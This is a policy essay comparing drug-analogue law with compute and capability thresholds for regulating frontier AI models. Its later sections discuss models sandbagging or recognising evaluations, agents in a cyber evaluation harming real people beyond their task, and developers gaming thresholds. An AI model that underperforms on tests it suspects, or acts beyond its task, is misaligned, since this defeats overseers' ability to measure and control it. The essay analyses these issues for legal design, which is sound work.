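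The structure test has proved much harder to repair. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Judge Babcock dismissed charges over AET, an antidepressant that Upjohn had sold in the early 1960s and later withdrawn. Prosecutors called it an analogue of two listed hallucinogens, DMT and DET. One DEA chemist testified that the structures were substantially similar because all three drugs are tryptamines, while another disagreed because the nitrogen-bearing part of AET is of a different type. Scientists did not agree on how to compare the structures, either. A federal prosecutor had earlier declined to charge Forbes over AET, and Forbes had obtained a report explaining that the government's experts were divided. Babcock held the clause unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET because no seller could have worked out beforehand whether the drug was an analogue.

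The ruling left the clause in force for other drugs, and some cases are easy. In *United States v. Roberts* (2004), the Second Circuit found the wording clear enough when applied to a chemical that differs from the listed drug GHB by two atoms and turns into GHB in the body. In less obvious cases, the meaning of "substantially similar" is still "an open question", as Neil Gorsuch put it in 2015, before he joined the Supreme Court. The Fourth Circuit later quoted the phrase.

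At Zencense's trial, the prosecution's chemist compared XLR-11 with JWH-018 using his own criteria and accepted that reasonable chemists could disagree with him. A former DEA chemist did disagree. The judge told jurors to give "substantially similar" its everyday meaning. They convicted the founders over XLR-11 and acquitted them over AM-2201, although AM-2201 is much closer to JWH-018. In Texas, another jury acquitted a retail chain of analogue charges for selling Zencense's XLR-11 products. Juries don't give reasons, so the acquittals may reflect doubts about what the defendants knew rather than about the chemistry. Even so, nobody could have predicted these verdicts from the molecules.

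The Ninth Circuit upheld the founders' drug convictions and rejected their vagueness argument. Felman and colleagues describe the decision as requiring only that two drugs share a significant core of structural features. They object that the core in this case, a pair of joined rings called an indole, is very common in medicines and in nature.

Courts have limited the unfairness mainly through what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's knowledge. Stephen McFadden supplied bath salts to a video store in Virginia, some of them with labels declaring that they contained no listed drugs or analogues. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside an appeals court ruling that the government had to prove only that he meant people to consume them. It must show either that the seller knew the substance was illegal under the drug schedules or the analogue clause, or that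 he knew which substance it was and knew the features that make it an analogue. Chief Justice John Roberts thought knowing a drug's identity should not suffice. He asked readers whether they could say which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled drug. (It is hydrocodone.)

This helps most where it is most needed, with people like Forbes who had grounds to think they were acting lawfully. It works less well when chemists disagree, because a seller can hardly know that two structures are substantially similar if the DEA's staff do not. In practice, concealment serves as evidence of knowledge. Zencense had secret storage units and imported XLR-11 under false labels, which suggested that its founders knew the product was illegal. The clause therefore works best against deliberate evaders, who were its original target. It does little for an honest company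 that wants to know in advance whether a new product is legal. According to Felman and colleagues, the government does not publish a list of the substances it regards as analogues.

### Defining whole families of molecules

A legislature can also ban a whole family of molecules by describing it. In July 2012 Congress added "cannabimimetic agents" to Schedule I. The term covers any substance that activates the CB1 receptor, the main target of cannabis in the brain, and belongs to one of five structural classes. Each class fixes a core structure and allows chemists' usual variations at stated positions, "whether or not substituted" further. Congress also named 15 members of the family, among them JWH-018 and AM-2201, so that nobody could dispute the obvious cases.

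This definition is far more precise than "substantially similar", because a chemist can compare a molecule with the template and a laboratory can test whether the molecule activates the receptor. But evaders can also see exactly what the definition leaves out. The template that covers JWH-018 requires a naphthyl group, a particular pair of carbon rings. XLR-11 has a smaller ring in that position, so it fell outside the new definition, and it was already on sale when the law passed.

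Fentanyl went through the same steps, with a broader template. The DEA (2017) announced that it would temporarily schedule fentanyl-related substances as a class, and Congress extended the resulting order several times. The HALT Fentanyl Act made the ban permanent in July 2025. The Act describes five kinds of modification to fentanyl's structure, such as replacing one ring with another. Any molecule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these modifications is in Schedule I, even if nobody has made it yet.

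Unlike the 2012 definition, this one has no test of effect. Prosecutors therefore don't have to argue about pharmacology, but the class can include molecules that do nothing, or that might even serve as antidotes. The burden falls mainly on researchers, who must meet the strictest controls to find out what a molecule does. With a drug as lethal as fentanyl, there is a good argument for accepting that burden, since the alternative is to wait for deaths before listing each variant.

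European data suggest that class-wide bans reduce the supply of the drug family they cover. After China, a main source country, banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class in 2021, supplies to Europe fell, although some production then moved to Europe. The EU's drugs agency (EUDA) attributes part of the decline in new substances to such controls. But makers also switched to other families. China controlled fentanyl's relatives as a class in 2019, and since then opioids called nitazenes have largely replaced them in Europe. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and another family, the orphines, is now replacing them. Five EU countries linked orphines to 18 deaths between June 2024 and January 2026.

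A class-wide definition therefore forces makers to find a new family of drugs that works and can be produced cheaply, which takes longer than a routine change such as adding a fluorine atom. The delay gives regulators more time, but the replacement may be no safer than the drug it displaced.

### Banning by effect: the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act

Britain tried to end the contest by banning substances for their effects, whatever their chemical structure. The Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, bans producing or supplying for human consumption almost anything that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Because that definition fits coffee and beer, the Act also needs a list of exemptions, which covers alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the older Misuse of Drugs Act. *Have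 legislative changes curbed use of 'legal highs'?*, an article in The Pharmaceutical Journal, notes that the ban applies regardless of a substance's potential for harm.

The policing minister, Mike Penning, promised in 2015 that the law would "put an end to the game of cat and mouse", words that Left Foot Forward's *Remember ministers said a blanket ban on anything psychoactive* (2018) later used to criticise the government. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales in high-street "head shops" had largely ended. It also found that use among adults had fallen considerably, mostly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 were taking the drugs. But The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of 'legal highs' move to streets following head shop closures* reported that street dealers had taken over the trade and were selling stronger drugs at higher prices.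 New substances still appeared, and use remained high among prisoners and homeless people.

Readers of the review drew opposite conclusions because they were measuring different things. The UN's drugs office, UNODC, judged that most of the Act's main aims appeared to have been achieved. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), from a group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the Act an extensive failure. The Act did well as a coverage definition, because sellers could no longer avoid the law by switching to a new molecule. The fall in use is weaker evidence, since comparing the years before and after cannot separate the Act's effect from other trends.

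Disputes then shifted to the exemptions. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is both a popular recreational drug and a hospital anaesthetic. In August 2017 trials in London and Taunton collapsed over the argument that the gas was an exempt medicine. Later that year, in *R v Chapman*, the Court of Appeal held that canisters sold for intoxication are not medicines merely because doctors use the same gas. In *R v Rochester*, in 2018, a defendant argued that the gas affects the nervous system only indirectly, and the court held that an indirect effect is enough. In both appeals the judges looked at what the seller was supplying the gas for, much as American judges look past the form of an investment to its substance.

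Britain kept its list of named drugs alongside the ban by effect. The Home Office has told Parliament that ministers can still add substances to the list after expert advice on their harms, and nitrous oxide was added in November 2023. The ban by effect covers a new drug from its first day on sale. Listing adds an offence of possession and heavier penalties for the drugs that experts judge harmful enough.

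### What a list of AI models would miss

If a statute listed AI models by name, as Schedule I lists opiates, every developer would know whether its models were covered. But a model has to exist before anyone can list it, so the list could not impose duties during training or require a test before first release. A similar delay is tolerable in drug law, but not in a law meant to prevent a catastrophe.

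A list would also age quickly. Suppose an agency needs $L$ months to list a model and a developer releases a successor every $T$ months. The developer's newest model is then on the list for a fraction of the time equal to

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{L}{T}\right)$$

If listing a model takes four months and a successor arrives every six, the newest model is covered one third of the time. If listing takes six months, the newest model is never covered. The list would be outpaced even if no developer tried to game it. Lists suit things that change more slowly, such as the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act.

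Drafters could add a clause for anything "substantially similar to a listed model", but they would first have to choose what to compare. Most large language models use a version of the transformer architecture, so a test based on architecture would cover nearly all of them, including harmless ones. Felman and colleagues see the same defect in a test based on the indole.

Comparing parameters has the opposite defect. Two models trained in the same way from different random starting points can behave much alike while their parameters look unrelated. A developer can also rearrange a model's parameters without changing anything it does. In a simple two-layer network with input $x$, parameter tables $W_1$ and $W_2$, and a fixed function $\sigma$ applied to each number in between,

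$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x)$$

for any $P$ that merely reorders the units in the middle. The two sides give the same output for every input, yet an entry-by-entry comparison of their parameters would find them different. An evasive chemist has to find a new molecule that still works, whereas this change costs almost nothing and is certain to work. An expert could detect simple reordering. Distillation is harder to deal with, because the smaller model can have another architecture and entirely different parameters. Parameter comparisons are still useful for identifying lightly modified copies of a listed model, which are the nearest thing to a drug's salts and isomers.

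That leaves similarity of effect, meaning what the models can do. The law would have to specify the tasks, the scores and how close a model must come to those scores. Otherwise a chess program could count as similar to a listed model because both play chess well. Drafters who specified all that would have written a capability threshold, with the listed model serving only as a benchmark.

As in securities law, a list can still help alongside a broader test. An agency could publish the models it considers covered, update the list often and state that unlisted models may also be covered.

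## Compute thresholds: the numeric line in frontier AI law

Applying a compute threshold requires only a count of the FLOP used to train a model, not a comparison with other models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first legal instrument to use one, and the American frontier AI laws that followed have closely copied its wording.

### The case for a number

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest legal argument for a compute threshold. It reaches much the same position as Heim and Koessler, which is unsurprising since Lennart Heim worked on both papers. Some AI companies supported the idea early. Pistillo and colleagues cite a May 2023 Microsoft policy paper that called a compute threshold perhaps "the best option on offer today".

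One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, because they have to reserve thousands of chips for a large run. California's SB 53 relies on this. It covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack.

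Compute is also hard to misstate by much. A company that rents out chips can confirm how many a customer used, and for how long, without learning anything about the model's design. To understate its compute tenfold, a developer would have to hide nine tenths of its chip use. Smaller errors matter less because the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth, and Heim and Koessler conclude that the exact measurement method is not critical.

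Compute thresholds also exempt most universities and start-ups without any test of their size, because few can afford a training run that large. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour at half its peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million and one of 10²⁶ about $110 million. The exemption shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and it rests on the assumption that small developers are not dangerous. California's legislators accepted that assumption only for the time being. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

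Pistillo and colleagues also argue that if dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, a law that waits for someone to observe them will apply too late. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared abruptly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. Pistillo and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. The same would be true of instructions for making a pathogen. Even if abilities develop steadily, a regulator may not see them until they work.

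These defenders all treat the compute threshold as only a first filter. Heim and Koessler would have it trigger notice to the government, testing and a risk assessment. The results would determine what precautions the developer must take. They would also allow some precautions to apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

### The lines in each law

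The 2023 order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the resulting models from theft and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois, California and New York, under its amended RAISE Act, all define a frontier model by the same figure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, also uses it.

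| Law | Line in FLOP | Effect of crossing it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer is covered | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Developer is covered | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Developer is covered | Takes effect January 2027 |
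| House draft (June 2026) | 10²⁶ | Developer is covered, subject to a revenue test | Not law |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Rebuttable presumption of "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The three state laws also reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenues. In July 2026 the sponsors of the House draft turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10²⁶ line. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also bar states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier AI.

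Policymakers chose both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ by looking at the models of 2023, not because researchers had found that models become dangerous at either level. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the most capable model on sale that year, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The White House chose 10²⁶, which no known model had reached, so its reporting duty was aimed at the next generation. EU negotiators, who settled their text in December 2023, chose 10²⁵, which GPT-4 had already passed and Google's Gemini probably had too. With compute growing fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to get from the EU threshold to the US one.

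No one had built a model above 10²⁶ when the threshold was first set, but developers had reached it by the time California adopted the same figure in its law in September 2025. xAI's Grok 3, released that February, a month after the revocation, was the first public model that outside estimates put above the threshold.

### A presumption in Europe, a fixed line in America

Under the state laws, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, even if its developer can prove that it is weak. The AI Act is closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend. Its test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to meet that test.

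Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates its model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining the calculation. It may at the same time use actual or forecast test results to argue that the model will not be among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not support the argument, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model with good protections still needs supervision.

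The standard set by "the most advanced models" rises as models improve, so a developer whose model is only slightly above 10²⁵ should find the presumption easier to rebut over time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Both corrections take time and expert staff, which the numeric threshold was meant to save, but only for models whose status is disputed.

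The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the guidelines do show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated this October.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. For each token, a model typically performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, training compute $C$ is therefore roughly

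$$C \approx 6PD$$

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model under California law. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

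A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half their peak speed, about 9,400 H100s would take 90 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor who has both the model's dimensions and the chip records can check one estimate against the other.

The short formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them at a time. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. A regulator who knew only the model's advertised size would put the full trillion into the formula and get 9 × 10²⁵, far above the EU's line. The correct figure is 2.9 × 10²⁴, well below the line, because the threshold is measured in operations and the idle parameters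 perform none.

The European Commission used the same arithmetic to set its indicative line of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, whose developers have basic duties such as documenting how they made them. The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are general-purpose. The Commission estimated the compute of eight models of roughly that size and found that most fell between 10²³ and 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Parameter count alone would have sorted them badly, since one model with 3.8 billion parameters was below the line at 7.5 × 10²², while one with only 600 million was above it because it had trained on eleven times as much text.

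This threshold also has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below 10²³ is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. American laws make a similar exception for narrow models by covering only foundation models, so a weather model stays outside them however much compute it uses. They have no equivalent rule to bring in models that fall below the threshold but can do a wide range of tasks.

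### What goes into the total

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Pistillo and colleagues observe that published estimates usually include only the final pretraining run. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only that run too. They pointed out that scaling laws describe pretraining, that developers fine-tune a model many times, and that later training added little to total compute, usually about 1% and at most about 14% in the cases they knew.

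By contrast, California counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar rule in Illinois. This broader count has held up better than counting pretraining alone. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. A model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of each would total 1.2 × 10²⁶, above California's 10²⁶ threshold, but would fall below it if only pretraining counted. Heim and Koessler had already cited evidence in 2024 that improvements after pretraining, which the narrower count leaves out, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute.

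The EU's rule is broader still. Developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. The European Commission includes even the synthetic data that developers discard, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

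A hypothetical developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. It uses the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to generate 3 trillion tokens of possible training text, and keeps the best tenth. Generating this text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the larger model's parameters are not being updated.

| Activity | FLOP | In the EU total? |
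|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating 3 trillion synthetic tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the larger model | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

The EU total is 1.06 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. It would be 7.2 × 10²⁴ if only pretraining counted, and 8.4 × 10²⁴ if the developer could ignore the synthetic text it discarded. Adding the larger model's own training would bring it to 4.7 × 10²⁵. Whether the model is covered therefore depends on a few lines in an annex. The exclusion in the last row matters most for the future of the threshold, because it lets a distilled model count as a small one.

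Some of these rules leave room for gaming. The Commission excludes synthetic data that anyone can obtain, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. The exclusion applies even to the company that produced the data, so our developer could publish its practice material, subtract 2.4 × 10²⁴ and fall below the line, though this would give its rivals a useful dataset. The guidelines also accept an estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, is within 30% of the true figure. An honest estimate of 8.2 × 10²⁴ would qualify here, and the developer would not notify anyone. A developer at 5 × 10²⁵ would still be above the line with the same margin.

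California's statute does not mention synthetic data, which leaves open whether the compute used to generate it counts toward the threshold. If every figure in the table were ten times larger, the developer would have used 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and another 2.4 × 10²⁵ on synthetic data. The total would pass 10²⁶ only if a court treated generating the data as part of the training run.

The American texts define the unit more carefully than the AI Act does. They count "integer or floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a movable decimal point, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Nearly all AI training uses floating-point operations today, but Heim and Koessler note that this could change. A developer that moved much of its training to whole-number arithmetic could then argue that most of its work did not count toward the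 threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should treat all operations equally whatever their floating-point precision, but this does not fully answer that argument.

### When someone else modifies the model

Companies often adapt models trained by others. If they all had a developer's full duties, a firm that briefly fine-tuned a model for customer service would have to assess it for catastrophic risks. The European Commission therefore treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

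For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second company could use 10²⁵ FLOP to improve the model and fall short of that test, even though the same compute would bring a new model to the systemic-risk line. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same work makes the company a provider. Whether it counts as a provider can therefore depend on how much the original developer disclosed.

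The one-third rule can also leave nobody responsible for reporting a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds 10²⁵, but the first company stayed below that threshold and the second added only 31% of the original compute. Neither has to notify the Commission unless it finds that the change was significant anyway or designates the model itself. California's definition has a similar weakness because it depends on how much compute a particular person used or intends to use.

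In Europe, a single company cannot split its own work in this way, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Releasing a new version under a new name does not restart the compute count. American drafters moved in the same direction between the two House texts. The June draft counted modifications that a developer applies to "such model", so a developer could argue that a heavily retrained version was a different model. The July House bill counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model".

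The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and calls it mainly forward-looking. The test suits changes that make a model more capable, which tend to need a lot of compute, but works poorly for changes that make it less safe. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, and any compute threshold low enough to catch it would also catch the customer-service firm.

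## Capability thresholds: covering a model for what it can do

A capability threshold covers a model once it can perform certain tasks at a certain level, regardless of the resources used to train it. Lawmakers who fear that AI will help criminals hack hospitals or power grids can write that ability into the definition. A regulator who counts FLOP must assume that more compute produced lower loss and that lower loss produced the ability. Testing for the ability removes the need for both assumptions, but it doesn't show how much harm the ability will cause.

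A capability threshold also keeps its meaning as training gets cheaper. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year (an invented rate). Three years from now, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today with only

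$$10^{26} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24}$$

A new model could do as much damage as an older one but be trained with too little compute to meet either the American or the EU threshold. Legislators would have to keep lowering a compute threshold to cover such models. A capability threshold would need no amendment, and it would also cover a small model that had gained the same ability through distillation.

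Some developers already get frontier results with less training compute than the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish concluded that regulators should also consider what a model can do.

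A threshold for cyber capability would also exempt a company that used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a poor model, or a good one that is no use for hacking. Because the test identifies a particular danger, lawmakers can match duties to it, such as requiring the developer of a model that finds security flaws to give software makers early warning.

### Three versions in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its abilities. The model had to show, or be easy to modify to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health. The order's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a developer could not escape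 the definition by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

This wording is a vague standard, since nobody could say how much help to a non-expert is substantial. The order required the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions and used the 10²⁶ threshold in the meantime. The department had not finished when President Trump revoked the order. The definition also required a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters". A developer that distilled a dangerous model to nine billion parameters would have escaped the definition, which defeats much of the purpose of defining models by what they can do.

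The EU's AI Act compares models with one another, because its "systemic risk" duties depend on matching the most advanced models, which the Act calls having "high-impact capabilities". Apart from the compute presumption, the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

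- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how readily it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
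- the number of registered end-users.

Only the benchmark item in Annex XIII directly measures how well the model performs. Parameters, data and compute measure what went into it, and user counts measure its popularity, so the Commission could make a case for designating a mediocre model that many European businesses use. Counting users makes sense because a flaw in a popular model affects many people at once, but it makes the annex broader than a capability threshold. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. Secondary sources report that the Commission has already designated a model by capability, but no Commission publication confirms this.

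A definition that compares models with the best of their time stops covering older models as better ones appear, while one that sets a fixed level of ability covers a growing number of models. Which problem is worse depends on how quickly defences improve. A model that can break into hospital computer systems may match the frontier in 2026 and be far behind it in 2028. Releasing its developer from the law at that point does little harm if hospitals have repaired every flaw the model could find, but the model is as dangerous as before if they are still running the same software.

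President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 uses a test instead of a description. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining the term. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, has the authority to decide whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

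Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development would qualify. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners so that the people who defend critical infrastructure get the model early. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. Its threshold covers cyber capability only, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

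### A threshold that few people can read

The agencies finished the framework in August 2026 but have not published it. It reportedly exempts American open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This fits badly with a definition based on ability, because two models with the same score would be treated differently depending on who made them and how they were released. Early government access is arguably most useful for open-weight models, since a developer cannot withdraw parameters that people have already copied.

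The best defence of the exemption is that open models lag behind closed ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If American open models lag by a similar amount, officials will already have seen the relevant abilities in a closed model. But the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, so under the exemption defenders now have less time to prepare than they would have had a year ago.

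Critics object that only large firms have read the framework. A start-up cannot tell whether its next model would qualify, while its biggest competitors can plan ahead. Defenders reply that a secret test is harder to train for. A developer that had the questions could train its model to fail them and avoid designation, or to answer them correctly and impress customers. Either way, the score would no longer reflect the model's ability.

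The reply justifies keeping the questions secret, but not the rest of the framework. Driving examiners publish the manoeuvres a learner must perform without revealing the route. The government could announce that a model qualifies if it can break into a defended company network without human help in half its attempts, and keep the test networks secret. It could also publish the exemptions, since training can't change whether a model is American.

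Secrecy does limited damage while the framework is voluntary, because nobody is penalized for crossing a threshold they cannot see. The objection to secrecy would be much stronger if Congress added fines or prison terms, because the Constitution bars vague criminal laws, an issue that troubled courts in the drug analogue cases. Developers may also be able to work out a secret threshold by submitting models. A company whose own cyber test scores closely track the secret test's could submit several versions of a model, each time choosing one that scores in the middle of the range where the threshold might lie. Each answer would halve that range, so seven answers would shrink it to 1/128 of its original width. An agency can slow this down by limiting how often a developer may ask.

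### What a test can miss

A capability threshold on its own comes too late for duties that apply during training, because testers cannot find an ability before the model has it. Developers can partly forecast a model's abilities. Kaplan notes that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not what reinforcement learning will add. Developers could also test versions saved during training, which works as long as no dangerous ability develops fully between tests.

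Even after training, the result depends on how hard the testers try. If a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will usually fail. Assuming that the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{k}$$

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. An attacker who can let the model try all night cares about the larger figure, whereas one whose first failure would alert the victim cares about the 5%. A law that covers models "capable of breaking into networks" leaves this open. It also leaves open which tools the model may use and whether testers should switch off its refusals. Testers often have less time and access than the model's eventual users, who will also benefit from techniques that nobody had invented when the test took place.

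High scores are more reliable than low ones. A model that writes a working attack plainly has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too early. A developer that wants to avoid the law benefits from weak testing, and could also train its model to fail at the relevant tasks. Larsen and colleagues, discussing perplexity limits, suggest that auditors give the model further training designed to bring out hidden abilities. If a little training restores the skill, the developer had only hidden it. The 2023 order's wording on easy modification would have covered such a model.

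A model might also underperform of its own accord if it recognised a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test how a model chooses to behave when it could misbehave, so their results are unreliable if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, and a model that suspects a test may still try. The 96% figure is therefore not evidence that models hide their abilities, but it suggests that a model with a reason to underperform would often be able to tell when to do so.

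How often a model suspects a test is also different from how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's automated audits found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how large the influence was, or in which direction. For a capability threshold, the useful experiment would be to give a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the scores.

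Tests also become less useful as models improve. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, appeared in 2020, the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

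This kind of saturation does more harm to definitions that compare models than to those that set a fixed score. If legislators had good reason to believe that danger began at 85% on MMLU, the test would still identify every model past that point. But it can no longer rank the best models against each other, which a definition like the EU's requires. Epoch AI's capabilities index reduces the problem by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones can separate models that all score near the top on easier ones. A law that used such an index would have to specify a version, or let the index's maintainers change who is covered whenever they revise it.

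Testing a model for dangerous abilities can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, beyond what their task required. The testers had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and was ready to resume most testing by the start of October. Restricting internet access makes an evaluation safer but less like a real attack, so the model's score may be too low. A law based on these tests also needs a rule for periods when nobody can run them. It could, for example, presume that an untested model is covered if its developer's previous model was.

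### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed in November 2026 to base limits partly on perplexity, which would avoid several of these difficulties. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, without first agreeing on a list of dangerous tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has also lasted better than most benchmarks.

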